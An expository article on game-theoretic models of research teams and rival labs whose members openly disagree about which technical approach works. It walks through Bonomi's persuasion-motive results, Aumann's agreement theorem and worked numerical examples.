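# Disagreement over research approaches in two-period races

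## Two players, two periods and beliefs that differ

A two-period race is one of the simplest models of competition in research. Two players work on the same hard problem, see the results of the first round, and then choose how hard to work in the second. Most economic models of this kind let the players differ in what they know, but here they differ in opinion. They have seen the same results and still expect different things from the technical methods, or approaches, they could work on.

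Suppose researchers at one AI lab are sure that a certain approach will solve the problem, researchers at another are sure it is a dead end, and each group knows what the other thinks. The believers might work harder for an early success in order to win the doubters over. Or they might be glad that a competitor is leaving a good approach alone, and avoid drawing attention to it. Their choice depends largely on whether they would gain or lose if the doubters changed their minds.

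The main formal treatment comes from the economist Giampaolo Bonomi. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi 2023) models a game between two coworkers who disagree about how to do their job. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi 2025), a reworked version from December 2025, replaces the first draft's all-or-nothing opinions with degrees of belief. Neither paper discusses AI. Coworkers gain from each other's success, while rival labs often lose by it, so each result needs to be checked again before it is applied to a race.

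### Effort and its price

This small example, adapted from the one that opens Bonomi's 2023 draft, shows how the model works. Each player picks an effort e between 0 and 1. Effort e produces a breakthrough, a success that everyone can see, with probability e if the approach works and never if it doesn't. A breakthrough is worth R = 1 to the player who makes it. Effort costs (c/2)e², which is 2e² when c = 4, so the same increase in effort costs more at higher levels of effort. Going from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.02, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 costs 0.18.

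An optimist thinks the approach works, and a skeptic thinks it doesn't. A convinced optimist who looks only at the current period chooses effort e to maximize e − 2e². Efforts of 0.1 and 0.4 each yield 0.08 on average, while the best choice, 0.25, yields 0.125. In general, the optimist raises effort until the cost of a little more (ce) equals the return from it (R), and so chooses e = R/c. A convinced skeptic expects only the cost and chooses 0. A player's prior is the probability that player gives to a claim before seeing any results. A player with prior p that the approach works chooses pR/c, which is 0.15 here if p is 0.6.

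After the first period both players see who had a breakthrough. In this example a single one settles the matter, because a dud approach cannot produce any. A skeptic who had left the approach even a sliver of probability moves, by Bayes' rule, straight to certainty that it works. (A prior of exactly zero is a nuisance here, since Bayes' rule can never shift it. Bonomi's 2023 draft gets round this with a statistical test: players keep their view until they meet results that would be very surprising if it were true and that the other player's view explains far better.)

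An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player, judging by their own beliefs, could do better by changing plan while the other keeps theirs. It can be found by working backwards from the second period. In that period there is no future left to influence, so an optimist picks 0.25 and a skeptic picks 0. Both players can work this out in advance, so in the first period they know that a breakthrough would raise the skeptic's later effort from 0 to 0.25. The optimist can take that into account when deciding how hard to try for one. The persuasion motive is the part of first-period effort that comes from wanting, or not wanting, to change the other player's later behaviour. Its size depends partly on the discount factor δ, the weight that players put on second-period payoffs. With δ = 1, those payoffs count in full.

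### Disagreement in the open

Economists usually explain differences of opinion by differences in information. Suppose both labs start by giving the approach a 0.5 probability of working. The second lab then runs a private test that a working approach passes 80% of the time and one that doesn't work passes 20% of the time. The approach fails, so the second lab lowers its estimate to 0.2. If it shares this estimate, the first lab can treat it as evidence of a failed test and lower its own estimate to 0.2 as well.

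Under open disagreement, the players have different priors, they know it, and each thinks the other is mistaken, not better informed. An optimist whose prior is 0.9 learns nothing from hearing that a skeptic's is 0.1, because the optimist already knew this and attributed it to bad judgement. Whether players disagree openly or have private information affects who works hard. Bonomi contrasts the 2025 model with Dong's 2018 model, in which players have private information and the player with bad news raises effort to look like a player with good news. Under open disagreement, nobody has any news to hide, and in a team the optimist takes the lead.

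Aumann's theorem on agreement does not rule out the disagreement between the optimist at 0.9 and the skeptic at 0.1, because they began with different priors. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event (the probabilities they reach after taking in their information) are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition, requiring that both people know the posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. The two labs with the private test began with the same prior, and they behave as the theorem requires.

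The theorem does not cover everyone who shares a prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014) identifies four assumptions that the proof uses but the usual statement omits. Two of them are that the people have common knowledge of which prior they share and that they have common knowledge that each of them updates by Bayes' rule. Lederman shows that weakening any one of the four allows cases in which people with a common prior knowingly disagree.

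Evidence narrows an open disagreement only gradually, and each side expects beforehand that it will favor its own view. Suppose the 0.9 optimist and the 0.1 skeptic, who both update by Bayes' rule, run the same test as before, this time in public. A pass would raise the skeptic's belief to 0.31, and a failure would lower it to 0.03. The optimist puts the probability of a pass at 0.74 and so expects the skeptic's belief to rise to about 0.23 on average. By the same calculation, the skeptic expects the optimist's belief to fall from 0.90 to about 0.77 on average. Bonomi relies on a similar effect in a 2023 draft and likens it to a general theorem that Kartik and colleagues published in 2021.

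### Can reasonable people start from different priors?

Many economists would deny that the 0.9 and the 0.1 can both belong to rational people. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gave the standard argument. Tastes are personal, and nobody can sensibly ask an expert what to like, but people do ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another for letting wishes influence them. In Aumann's view, people with different information may reach different probabilities, but people "who have always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational ground for doing so.

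Aumann granted that a theory with distinct priors is mathematically consistent, but he complained that in practice it predicts too little. His example was a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses, and where sound play gives the first player 1 at the second's expense. If the two players may hold different probabilities, the game also has a looser kind of equilibrium in which each expects to win 3. This may seem less absurd to someone who studies races than it did to Aumann, since it is not unusual for two labs to both expect to win the same race. His complaint still has force, because the theory cannot explain behaviour if nearly any behaviour counts as rational given suitable beliefs.

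*Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, supports the objection with a different argument, that a rational prior has to fit with reasonable beliefs about where priors come from. Suppose a researcher favours an approach because her supervisor did, and knows that a different supervisor would have made her a skeptic. She will have some trouble explaining why her own prior deserves more trust than the skeptical one.

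The usual reply starts from how people behave. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asked why economists accept personal tastes but not personal probabilities. In a passage Lederman quotes, Morris points out that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so an assumption that rules this out is bound to miss important features of the world. Lederman's own examples are scientists who have argued in print for decades and jurors at the end of a long trial.

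This is a decent reason to study models with different priors, but a weaker reason to believe that any given pair of labs fits such a model. Lederman's constructions show that public disagreement can also arise under a common prior, and labs with unpublished results surely differ in information as well as in judgement.

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* tries to refute, in general, the charge that anything can happen once priors differ, and Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004) gives a good worked counterexample. Two people with no private information bargain over how to divide a sum. Each is optimistic about how often he will get to make the offers, which determines bargaining power in this model. Each also expects events to persuade the other that he is right, so both hold out even though waiting costs them money. Yildiz showed that they reach agreement on a particular date, which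 both can calculate at the start. By then their opinions still differ, but learning has slowed so much that waiting for the other to change his mind is no longer worthwhile. If their opinions are firm enough from the outset, they settle at once, because the delay requires both optimism and the prospect of persuasion.

Aumann's practical complaint does not apply to Bonomi's game, for a similar reason. The players disagree only about how productive effort on the approach is. They agree about what each of them will do, given what each believes. With a single approach available, the game in Bonomi's 2025 version has exactly one equilibrium. This answers the worry about vagueness but not the worry about rationality. A reader who agrees with Aumann about rationality can still take the model as a description of people who are somewhat overconfident, and Bonomi says openly in the 2023 draft that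 the model builds in overconfidence.

### The stake, and what makes a race

The stake, s, is how much a player gains from one unit of the other's success. A player's payoff in a period is the value of their own breakthrough, plus s times the value of the other player's, minus the cost of effort. The other player's breakthrough adds 0.5 to a player's payoff when s = 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 when s = −0.5. The two players are a team if the stake is positive and rivals in a race if it is negative. In a race, an optimist may well prefer that the skeptic stay skeptical.

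The stake s has no effect on effort in the last period, because nothing a player does then can change what the other produces. The optimist therefore picks 0.25 whatever s is. Bonomi chose these additive payoffs so that persuasion would be the only strategic link between the players. This makes the model somewhat less realistic for races where the first success takes the whole prize. There, the value of a player's breakthrough depends on whether the other has had one too, and a single number s cannot represent that.

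The two versions of the paper differ here in a way that matters for rivals. Bonomi's 2023 draft assumes a positive stake, writes it as β, and considers the negative case briefly near the end. In the 2025 version every team member draws the same payoff from the team's output, whoever produced it, so rivals cannot appear in the model at all. (The letter β survives in that version with a new meaning, the discount factor.)

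Bonomi names three conditions that the motivating cases share: the players knowingly hold extremely different beliefs about an approach, at least some of them gain by converting others, and they persuade through the results of their work. The leading example, the development of the first iPhone, meets all three. Steve Jobs thought the product would appeal only to a "pocket protector" crowd, and a group of Apple engineers built prototypes in secret and showed him demonstrations until he changed his mind. However, one anecdote about a successful product is weak evidence that Jobs's doubt made the engineers work harder.

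Bonomi's other examples include the space race and the "standards wars" between incompatible technologies, such as alternating and direct current. These contests between rivals seem closer to competition between labs, but the rivals aimed much of their persuasion at outsiders. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to impress newly independent countries that were choosing a political system, and firms in a standards war try to persuade consumers and regulators as well as competitors. Bonomi's game has no such audience, so players can change only their own beliefs and each other's.

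## Why an optimist works harder when the other player is skeptical

Suppose the two players in the example are teammates with a stake of s = 1, so that each values the other's breakthrough as highly as their own. As before, effort costs 2e², a breakthrough is worth R = 1, and seeing one would raise the skeptic's second-period effort from 0 to 0.25.

The optimist therefore has two reasons to want an early breakthrough, and both appear in the condition that Bonomi's 2023 draft gives for the optimist's best first-period effort:

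c·e = R + s·R·(0.25 − 0)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, R is the immediate value of a breakthrough, and the remaining term is the persuasion motive. The optimist is sure that the approach works, so they count the skeptic's extra 0.25 of effort as a 25% chance of one more breakthrough, which is worth s·R to them. With c = 4, the condition becomes 4e = 1.25, and the optimist's effort rises from 0.25 to 0.3125. If the other player were already an optimist, the bracket would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the persuasion motive would disappear.

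Raising effort from 0.25 to 0.3125 lowers the optimist's expected first-period payoff from their own work, e − 2e², by about 0.008. But it also raises the chance of converting the skeptic by 0.0625, and a converted skeptic is worth 0.25 to the optimist in the second period. This adds about 0.016, so the optimist's total expected payoff rises slightly.

### What a mixed pair produces

If the approach really works, the optimist produces 0.3125 breakthroughs on average in the first period and 0.25 in the second. The skeptic produces nothing in the first period and, with probability 0.3125, works at 0.25 in the second, which adds about 0.08 and brings the mixed pair's total to about 0.64. Two optimists would each produce 0.25 in both periods, for a total of 1.0, and two skeptics would produce nothing. The mixed pair therefore produces more than the average of the two like-minded pairs, which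 is 0.5, but much less than two optimists.

An outside observer who gives the approach a 60% chance of working should multiply all these totals by 0.6, which leaves their order unchanged. If the approach doesn't work, every pair produces nothing, and in the first period the optimist in the mixed pair wastes more effort than either member of an optimistic pair.

The persuasion motive accounts for a little over half of the gain from 0.5 to 0.64. Bonomi's appendix compares the main result with two simpler cases. In the first, the players do not know that they disagree, so they never consider the other view, and the mixed pair in the example produces exactly 0.5. In the second, the players know that they disagree but ignore the future. The optimist works at 0.25 and converts the skeptic a quarter of the time without trying to, which brings the total to about 0.56. The remaining 0.08 comes from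 the optimist working harder to persuade the skeptic.

Bonomi proves a more general result for the case where the skeptic sees no reason to work. If the optimist is right, a mixed pair produces at least as much as the average of the two like-minded pairs. If the skeptic is right and effort still produces a little, a mixed pair may produce more or less than that average. The optimist's extra work adds to early output, but it also makes the optimist more likely to discover the truth and work less.

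### When a skeptic is worth more than a second optimist

The draft also claims, more boldly, that a mixed pair can outproduce two optimists. In the example, this would require the optimist to raise first-period effort to 0.6. The pair would then produce 0.6 in the first period, 0.25 from the optimist in the second, and 0.15 from the skeptic, for a total of 1.0. An optimist chooses 0.6 only if the stake is 5.6, since 4 × 0.6 = 1 + 5.6 × 0.25.

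For other costs and rewards, write h for R/c, the effort of an optimist who ignores the future. Bonomi shows that the mixed pair wins if and only if

s > (2 − h) / (h(1 + h))

The threshold falls as h rises, because a converted skeptic then works harder and is more valuable. It reaches its minimum of 2 at h = 0.5, where the optimist would need full effort, e = 1, to match two optimists. Beyond that point, where c is less than 2R, even full effort is not enough.

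A stake of 5.6 means a player would give up five breakthroughs of their own to see a colleague make one. Few coworkers value each other's output that much. The condition is more plausible when the skeptic controls something the optimist cannot supply. In the iPhone case, the engineers could not launch a phone without Steve Jobs's approval, so convincing him mattered far more to them than gaining another worker. Even then, the formula fits only roughly, because it treats the skeptic as an ordinary worker whose effort is very valuable to the optimist.

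Even if a mixed pair produced more, the optimist would not prefer it. With s = 1, the optimist's expected payoff over both periods is about 0.32 with a skeptic and 0.75 with another optimist, who contributes from the start and needs no persuading. Bonomi notes that when there is one approach and it works, an optimist is always better off with another optimist. A manager who counts breakthroughs and does not bear the cost of the effort might prefer a mixed pair.

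### Working for evidence

Economists had already found that open disagreement can make people work harder to find evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who investigates a question for a decision maker. Both want the decision to fit the facts, but they start with different guesses about them. Suppose the decision maker's guess is 0, the adviser's is 1, and the decision maker would give new evidence the same weight as her original guess. The adviser expects the evidence to average 1, which would move the decision maker's guess from 0 to 0.5. An adviser who also started at 0 would expect no change on average, and would have less reason to investigate.

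This persuasion motive depends on the adviser's confidence about what the evidence will show. Che and Kartik also considered an adviser who shares the decision maker's opinion but wants a different decision. That adviser would welcome a change in her decision but does not expect the evidence to produce one, and so has no persuasion motive of this kind. Bonomi's optimist resembles the adviser with a different opinion, working harder because the results seem likely to be favorable.

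The adviser can also hide what he finds, which a player in Bonomi's game cannot do. The decision maker knows this, so when he reports nothing, she suspects that he found something unwelcome and leans away from his view. He then has a further reason to work, because he needs evidence to overcome her suspicion. The drawback is that he does hide some findings. Che and Kartik conclude that the decision maker does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. If the disagreement is small enough, he hides very little but still has a meaningful motive to persuade her.

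In Bonomi's game, both players do work that produces the output and also persuades. A skeptical teammate can withdraw effort, unlike the adviser's boss, who contributes none.

### Three reasons to work

The convinced skeptic in the 2023 example makes no effort at the start, so has none to withdraw. The 2025 version allows for milder skepticism. A success is worth 0.2 if the approach is good and 0.05 if it is poor. Effort is equally likely to produce a success in either case, so players learn about the approach from the size of a success, and a failure leaves their beliefs unchanged. Both players receive the full value of the team's output (α = 1), so each has a stake of 1. Effort costs ½e², and δ = 1.

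Suppose the optimist's prior that the approach is good is 0.9 and the skeptic's is 0.1. The optimist expects a success to be worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.185, and the skeptic expects 0.065. With this cost function, a player in the last period chooses an effort equal to the expected return, so the players would choose efforts of 0.185 and 0.065 in the second period if they had learned nothing in the first.

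First-period effort has three parts:

effort = m + δ·m·(m − n) + (3/2)·δ·V

Here m is the player's own expected return, n is the other player's, and V is the variance of the return under the player's own prior. The three parts are the expected current gain, the persuasion motive and the value of learning.

The optimist's expected current gain is 0.185. The optimist also has a persuasion motive, because a success would change how hard the skeptic works. The optimist sees a 90% chance that the success would turn out to be worth 0.2, in which case the skeptic would work at 0.2 from then on, and a 10% chance that it would be worth only 0.05, in which case the skeptic would drop to 0.05. On average, the optimist expects a success to raise the skeptic's effort from 0.065 to 0.185. The optimist values each unit of this 0.12 increase at 0.185, so the persuasion motive adds 0.0222.

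Learning is valuable because players who know the return can work hard when it is high and save their effort when it is low. For a player at 0.9, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.15², or about 0.0020, and the value of learning is one and a half times this, or 0.0030. A third of that value comes from the player's own better-chosen effort, and the rest comes from the teammate's, which the player benefits from without doing the work. The teammate's share is also a benefit from changing the other player's behaviour, but it exists even when the two agree. The persuasion motive in the formula covers only the part that depends on disagreement.

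A similar motive appears in bandit games, where players choose between a safe option and a risky one that they can learn about by trying it. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) describes the "encouragement effect", which Bolton and Harris named in 1999. A player experiments more now because this leads the others to experiment in the future, and their findings will arrive sooner. The effect does not require players to disagree. It is absent from the games that the paper analyses because a player's best choice in them does not depend on the value of later play.

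The table adds up the three parts for the optimist, the skeptic, and a player at 0.5 whose teammate is also at 0.5.

| Player's prior | Teammate's prior | Current gain | Persuasion motive | Value of learning | First-period effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1850 | +0.0222 | 0.0030 | 0.2102 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0650 | −0.0078 | 0.0030 | 0.0602 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.1334 |

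### Why the skeptic slackens

The skeptic's persuasion motive is negative. The skeptic thinks a success would probably be worth only 0.05 and that seeing this would discourage the optimist, whose effort the skeptic expects to fall from 0.185 to 0.065 on average. This would hurt the skeptic, who shares in everything the optimist produces without sharing the effort. Even a poor approach yields something, so the skeptic benefits when the optimist works too hard on it. The skeptic therefore works a little less, choosing an effort of 0.0602 instead of the 0.0680 that the same player would choose alongside another skeptic.

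The two players expect equal and opposite changes in each other's effort, but they value those changes differently. The optimist values 0.12 more effort from the skeptic at 0.12 × 0.185. The skeptic values the loss of 0.12 of the optimist's effort at only 0.12 × 0.065, because the skeptic expects that effort to achieve little. The optimist therefore adds nearly three times as much effort as the skeptic cuts, for a net increase of 0.12², or 0.0144. The net effect of persuasion on total effort is always δ times the square of the gap between the expected returns, so it is never negative in a team.

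*Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch 2016) puts more weight on how disagreement discourages effort. A principal and an agent share a goal but disagree about which policy will reach it, which makes the agent harder to motivate, so the principal often gives way on the policy. Che and Kartik find that handing over the decision can instead reduce effort, because an adviser who makes the decision himself has nobody left to persuade. Whether deference helps thus depends on whether the worker is held back by having to follow a policy he thinks is wrong or by having no one to convince.

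### How output depends on the mix of beliefs

Proposition 1 of the 2025 version extends the optimist's response to every player. For a given prior of their own, players work harder in the first period when the team's average optimism is lower. A player with a prior of 0.9 chooses an effort of 0.1880 with a teammate at 0.9, 0.1991 with one at 0.5, and 0.2102 with one at 0.1. The skeptic follows the same rule, choosing 0.0680 with another skeptic and 0.0602 with an optimist.

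Proposition 2 compares teams that have the same average optimism. The more a team's members disagree, measured by the average squared difference between their priors, the higher the team's expected output over the two periods. The increase equals the amount of disagreement multiplied by a number that Bonomi calls κ. This number depends on the team's average optimism and on the beliefs of whoever is forecasting the output, but it is positive even for a forecaster who is certain that the approach is poor.

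The players at 0.9 and 0.1 have an average prior of 0.5, so the right comparison is with two players who are both at 0.5. Total first-period effort is 0.2705 for the mixed pair and 0.2669 for the like-minded pair, a difference of only 0.0036. Persuasion adds 0.0144 to the mixed pair's effort, but most of this is offset because confident players have less to learn. The value of learning adds only 0.0061 to the mixed pair's effort, compared with 0.0169 for the like-minded pair. For a forecaster who gives the approach a 50% chance of being good, expected output over both periods is 0.0681 for the mixed pair and 0.0676 for the like-minded pair, a gain of less than 1%.

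The gain survives even when the approach is poor and an early success reveals this. In the example, the success itself is worth 0.05. After it, both players cut their effort to 0.05, which lowers expected output in the second period by 0.0075. The immediate gain is larger than this loss, so more early successes still mean more output. The 2025 version assumes that returns are small (below 0.25 for a pair with full sharing), which ensures that the immediate gain always exceeds the later loss. The 2023 draft covers a wider class of cases, so it leaves open whether output still rises when the skeptic is right.

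The result can easily reverse unless both pairs have the same average optimism. For example, two players at 0.9 have a total first-period effort of 0.3761, compared with 0.2705 for the mixed pair. In the 2025 version with a single approach, making either player more optimistic always raises total effort and output, so a mixed pair can never beat two players who are both as optimistic as its optimist. This agrees with the 2023 example, where the stake had to exceed a threshold of at least 2, because equal sharing fixes the stake at 1.

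Disagreement can still raise first-period effort, but only as much as a small increase in a shared prior from 0.50 would. Two players with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 put in the same first-period effort as two players who share a prior of about 0.512.

### If they do not know that they disagree

Players respond to a teammate's skepticism only if they know about it. If the optimist and the skeptic each assume that the other thinks as they do, neither sees a need to convert the other or protect the other's enthusiasm, so the persuasion motive is zero for both. The optimist chooses an effort of 0.1880 and the skeptic chooses 0.0680, for a total of 0.2561.

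This is less than the 0.2669 for the two players at 0.5. Without the persuasion motive, the only remaining effect of the disagreement is that both players are too confident to care much about learning. Expected output then falls as hidden disagreement grows, as the 2025 version notes. A manager who brought together people with opposite views and encouraged them to keep quiet about it would weaken their interest in learning without getting the extra effort that comes from wanting to persuade each other.

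### Sorting people into teams

A manager with a fixed workforce cannot replace every skeptic with an optimist but can choose how to pair them. Under Proposition 3, the manager should pair the most optimistic worker with the most pessimistic, the next most optimistic with the next most pessimistic, and so on, which economists call negative sorting. This gives the workers who most want to persuade others the most skeptical partners. With two workers whose priors are 0.9 and two whose priors are 0.1, total first-period effort is 0.5410 in mixed pairs and 0.5122 in like-minded pairs. If priors are spread symmetrically across the workforce, greater disagreement also raises the total output of the best set of pairs (Proposition 4). In both results the members of a pair know each other's priors, and the manager needs to know them too.

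### How large is the persuasion motive?

The persuasion motive has a modest effect compared with optimism itself. In the 2025 example, it raises the optimist's effort by 0.0222, or 12% of the expected current gain. Changing a player's own prior from 0.1 to 0.9 raises that gain by 0.12, more than five times as much. An observer could predict the players' efforts fairly well from what each thought of the approach, without knowing what they thought of each other.

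The persuasion motive is small because a converted skeptic offers only a chance of another success. An early success is worth its full value today. Converting the skeptic adds that value multiplied by the increase in the skeptic's later effort, the discount factor and the stake. In the 2023 example, the skeptic's later effort rises by 0.25, and the persuasion motive adds 25% to the optimist's effort when s = 1. In the 2025 version, the assumption of small returns keeps this addition below 25% for any pair.

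Persuasion might matter more in a longer game, because a skeptic who changes sides early has many periods left in which to help. But a longer game also gives the optimist more chances to persuade, so there may be less urgency to succeed at the first. Bonomi says the qualitative results of the 2023 draft carry over to any finite number of periods, but the two-period examples cannot show which effect is larger. Neither version of the paper measures the persuasion motive in real teams.

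The direction of the effect also depends on the assumption that more effort gives more information about the approach. Bonomi shows that if hard work made the two views harder to tell apart, a player who wanted to persuade would work less. Suppose an optimist thinks that a method works with almost no tuning, while a skeptic thinks that any method can be made to work with enough tuning. A good result after six months of tuning is consistent with both views, so it won't persuade the skeptic. The same result after a week is much harder to reconcile with the skeptic's view, so the optimist has a reason to stop tuning early.

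## Disagreement over which of two approaches works

With only one approach, the optimist wants an early breakthrough and the skeptic would rather avoid one, so disagreement makes one player work harder and the other work less hard. A second approach can remove this difference in incentives. Suppose Ann is sure that approach A works and approach B does not, while Bob is sure of the opposite. Each plans to work hard on an approach that the other considers worthless, and each thinks the other would do better after switching. Bonomi calls this disagreement between approaches "competition of ideas".

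Ann and Bob want the same thing but still have reason to influence each other. *Slow persuasion* (2019) calls this a belief-based conflict of interest. Each expects the results to change the other's mind.

Bonomi uses the heavy metal band Metallica and its producers as an example. According to a case study Bonomi quotes, both sides wanted to make the best record in the world but disagreed about how. They competed to find the best idea and then developed it together, which is roughly the order of events in the model.

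### Both players now want to persuade

The June 2024 version of *The Disagreement Dividend* adds a second approach to the example in which effort costs 2e², a breakthrough is worth R = 1 and the stake is s = 1. In the second period Ann will work at 0.25 on A. Bob will work at 0.25 on B unless something changes his mind. Ann thinks that this effort will produce nothing on B and would produce 0.25 breakthroughs on A. Bonomi's condition for her best first-period effort is therefore

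c·e = R + s·(R_A − R_B)·0.25

where R_A = 1 and R_B = 0 are the returns that Ann expects from a unit of effort on each approach. With c = 4 this becomes 4e = 1.25, so Ann chooses 0.3125. Bob's condition is the same with A and B exchanged, and he chooses 0.3125 too.

The optimist chose this same effort to get a skeptic working, but Ann expects Bob to work at 0.25 whatever happens and hopes to redirect him.

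If both approaches work, Ann and Bob together produce an average of 0.625 breakthroughs in the first period and 0.5 in the second, a total of 1.125. Two players who are optimistic about both approaches work at 0.25 throughout and produce 1.0. With a single approach, a mixed pair needed a stake of 5.6 to match two optimists at these costs, but with two approaches, any positive stake is enough for Ann and Bob to beat two optimists.

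The extra output comes entirely from the harder work in the first period. Converting the other player adds nothing, because when both approaches work, Bob's effort is worth as much on B as on A. Each player is trying to save the other from a mistake the other isn't making. Trying two approaches at once adds nothing either, because duplicated research carries no penalty in the model. About one time in ten, both players have a breakthrough. This refutes both views, and under Bonomi's rule neither player then switches.

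### When only one approach works

Bonomi's 2024 version generalizes the example in two propositions. Proposition 3 covers the case where the two approaches are equally productive and each player has to start on the approach they favor but can choose freely in the second period. The disagreeing pair's expected output is then at least as high as any like-minded pair's, whatever view the like-minded players share and wherever they start. It is strictly higher if more effort always raises the chance of converting the other player.

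In Proposition 4, the players can choose their approach in both periods, under an added condition called equal falsifiability. Its first part reaches the same conclusion as Proposition 3 for equally productive approaches. The second part concerns a manager who knows that exactly one approach is good and thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. On average, this manager also gets at least as much from a disagreeing pair as from any like-minded pair.

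Suppose that A works and B doesn't. Bob's work on B yields nothing, so he and Ann produce about 0.64 breakthroughs, just as the skeptic and the optimist did with one approach. By symmetry, the total is the same if B works instead. A like-minded pair averages at most 0.5, since it may put all its effort into the approach that fails. A conversion is useful here, and it accounts for slightly more than half of the gain.

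The comparison is a little unfair to the like-minded pair, because players in this version of the model consider only their own view and their partner's, so two people who agree never change their minds. Two optimists who started on different approaches and then both followed whichever one succeeded would average about 0.56. That is still below the disagreeing pair's 0.64, but it closes about half of the gap.

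### Discrediting the other approach

Ann could also try to persuade Bob by working on B herself and showing that it fails, but in the example this would be pointless. She expects no breakthrough from B, and a failure would not contradict Bob's view, because he knows that even a good approach usually fails.

Working on the approach they think worthless might make sense for both players if the evidence were different. Suppose there is a test that takes little work, which a good approach always passes and a poor one passes one time in ten, and that players change their minds only when they see something their own view rules out. Bob could put a pass by A down to luck, but he would have to give up his view of B if B failed. Ann might then do just enough work on B to run the test, while Bob did the same with A. Both would spend the first period working half-heartedly on an approach they didn't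 believe in, and they could end up producing less than two players who agreed.

This problem doesn't arise in Proposition 3 because the players are assigned to approaches. It doesn't arise in Proposition 4 because of equal falsifiability, which means that a given amount of effort is equally informative whether a player spends it on an approach they think good or on one they think poor. Ann then can't persuade Bob any better by discrediting B than by showing that A works. She also expects more output from A, so she works on A.

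Equal falsifiability holds if both kinds of approach are equally likely to produce a success and the size of the success reveals which kind produced it, as in the 2025 version. It also holds if output varies with effort plus symmetric random noise. The simple example doesn't meet the condition, but this is harmless because a success in that example is more convincing than a failure.

Bonomi presents the condition as sufficient, and the result often holds under a weaker one. Suppose that Ann's chance of persuading Bob rises in proportion to her effort, at one rate on A and another on B. She then picks whichever approach offers the higher return per unit of effort, counting both output and persuasion. Working on A offers a return of at least 1, so she puts in an effort of at least 0.25 on whichever approach she picks. If the approaches are equally good, the pair loses nothing by her choice.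 Half-hearted work is a danger only when a little effort provides most of the chance of persuading Bob, as with the low-effort test. Even then, Ann has less reason to run the test if Bob's work on B is likely to reveal the same flaw.

As in the case with one approach, the results also depend on hard work being informative. Bonomi notes that if hard work obscured the truth, disagreement over which approach works would lower both players' effort, and no pair would outproduce two people optimistic about both approaches when the approaches are equally good.

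### First-period effort in the 2025 version

As in the 2025 example with one approach, a success is worth R = 0.2 on a good approach and r = 0.05 on a poor one, and δ = 1. Ann's priors are now (1, 0), meaning she is certain that A is good and B is poor. Bob's are (0, 1). A success reveals an approach's true value even to someone who had ruled that value out.

Ann's expected current gain from a unit of effort on A is 0.2. She also hopes that a success will make Bob switch to A. Without her success or one of his own, Bob would put 0.2 units of effort into B, where Ann thinks each unit is worth only 0.05. Moving that effort to A gains her 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03.

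If Bob does have a success, Ann expects it to show him that B is poor. He would then believe in neither approach, and would work at only 0.05 unless she could show him that A was good. Suppose he would spend this small effort on B, where Ann thinks it would yield 0.0025. With a success of her own to show him, he would work at 0.2 on A and yield 0.04, so her success is worth 0.0375 to her in this case. Writing e_A and e_B for the two players' efforts, Ann's best choice is

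e_A = 0.2 + 0.03·(1 − e_B) + 0.0375·e_B

Bob's equation has the same form, so both choose about 0.2317. The general formula, with D for the difference R − r, is

effort = R + δ·R·D·(1 + r) / (1 − δ·r·D)

The first term is the expected current gain and the second is the persuasion motive. Two players who are certain that both approaches are good have nothing to persuade each other of, and each chooses an effort of 0.2. The best level for the pair would be 0.4, but each player chooses less because effort benefits both players and each counts only their own share. Disagreement closes about a sixth of the gap between 0.2 and 0.4.

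When the players disagree over which of two approaches works, both add about 0.032 to their effort. With one approach and equally extreme priors, the optimist would add 0.03 and the skeptic would cut their effort by 0.0075.

In this version, neither player gains by trying to discredit the other's approach. If Ann worked on B and had a success, she would expect it to convince Bob that B was poor but give him no reason to believe in A. He would then think both approaches poor and cut his effort from 0.2 to 0.05, rather than work hard on A. For Ann, a unit of effort on B is therefore worth at most 0.05, compared with about 0.23 on A.

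### How good the approaches have to be

Proposition 5 compares Ann and Bob with every like-minded pair, from the viewpoint of a forecaster who gives each approach the same probability p of being good. The game has several equilibria, so Bonomi measures each pair by its most productive one. The result has two cases:

- If δ < r/(R − r), the disagreeing pair has higher expected output than any like-minded pair, for every p from 0 to 1.
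- If δ ≥ r/(R − r), there is a threshold p̄, at least 0 and below 1, such that the disagreeing pair has higher expected output than every like-minded pair if and only if p is above p̄. The threshold is 0 only when δ equals r/(R − r) exactly.

The best like-minded pair is certain that both approaches are good, so it is the benchmark. In the example, r/(R − r) = 0.05/0.15 = 1/3. With δ = 1, the second case applies and the threshold is about 0.07.

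| Probability that each approach is good | Output of Ann and Bob | Output of two optimists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0397 | 0.0400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0543 | 0.0542 |
| 0.5 | 0.1101 | 0.1060 |
| 1 | 0.1727 | 0.1600 |

Ann and Bob can do worse than two optimists when the approaches are poor, because each of them believes in only one. If Ann has a success on A worth just 0.05, she has no other approach she believes in, so she cuts her effort. Two optimists who learn that A is poor still believe in B and switch to it. Players who care little about the second period (a low δ) have a weaker motive to persuade each other, but the later loss of effort also counts for less in total output, so a low δ helps the disagreeing pair.

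The threshold of 0.07 corrects a slip in the proof. The proof's final step uses a formula for the optimists' output that ignores their ability to change approach after a disappointing success, which would put the threshold near 0.01. An earlier step gives the fuller formula, and with it both cases of the proposition still hold in this example.

A forecaster who gives both approaches the same chance is a special case. If A is certainly good and B is certainly poor, two players who both favor A produce 0.16, while Ann and Bob produce about 0.114 because much of Bob's effort is wasted. Bonomi says the result extends to approaches that are "sufficiently similar", and the example gives a rough idea of how similar they must be. If A is certainly good, Ann and Bob outproduce two supporters of A only when B has at least a 79% chance of being good too.

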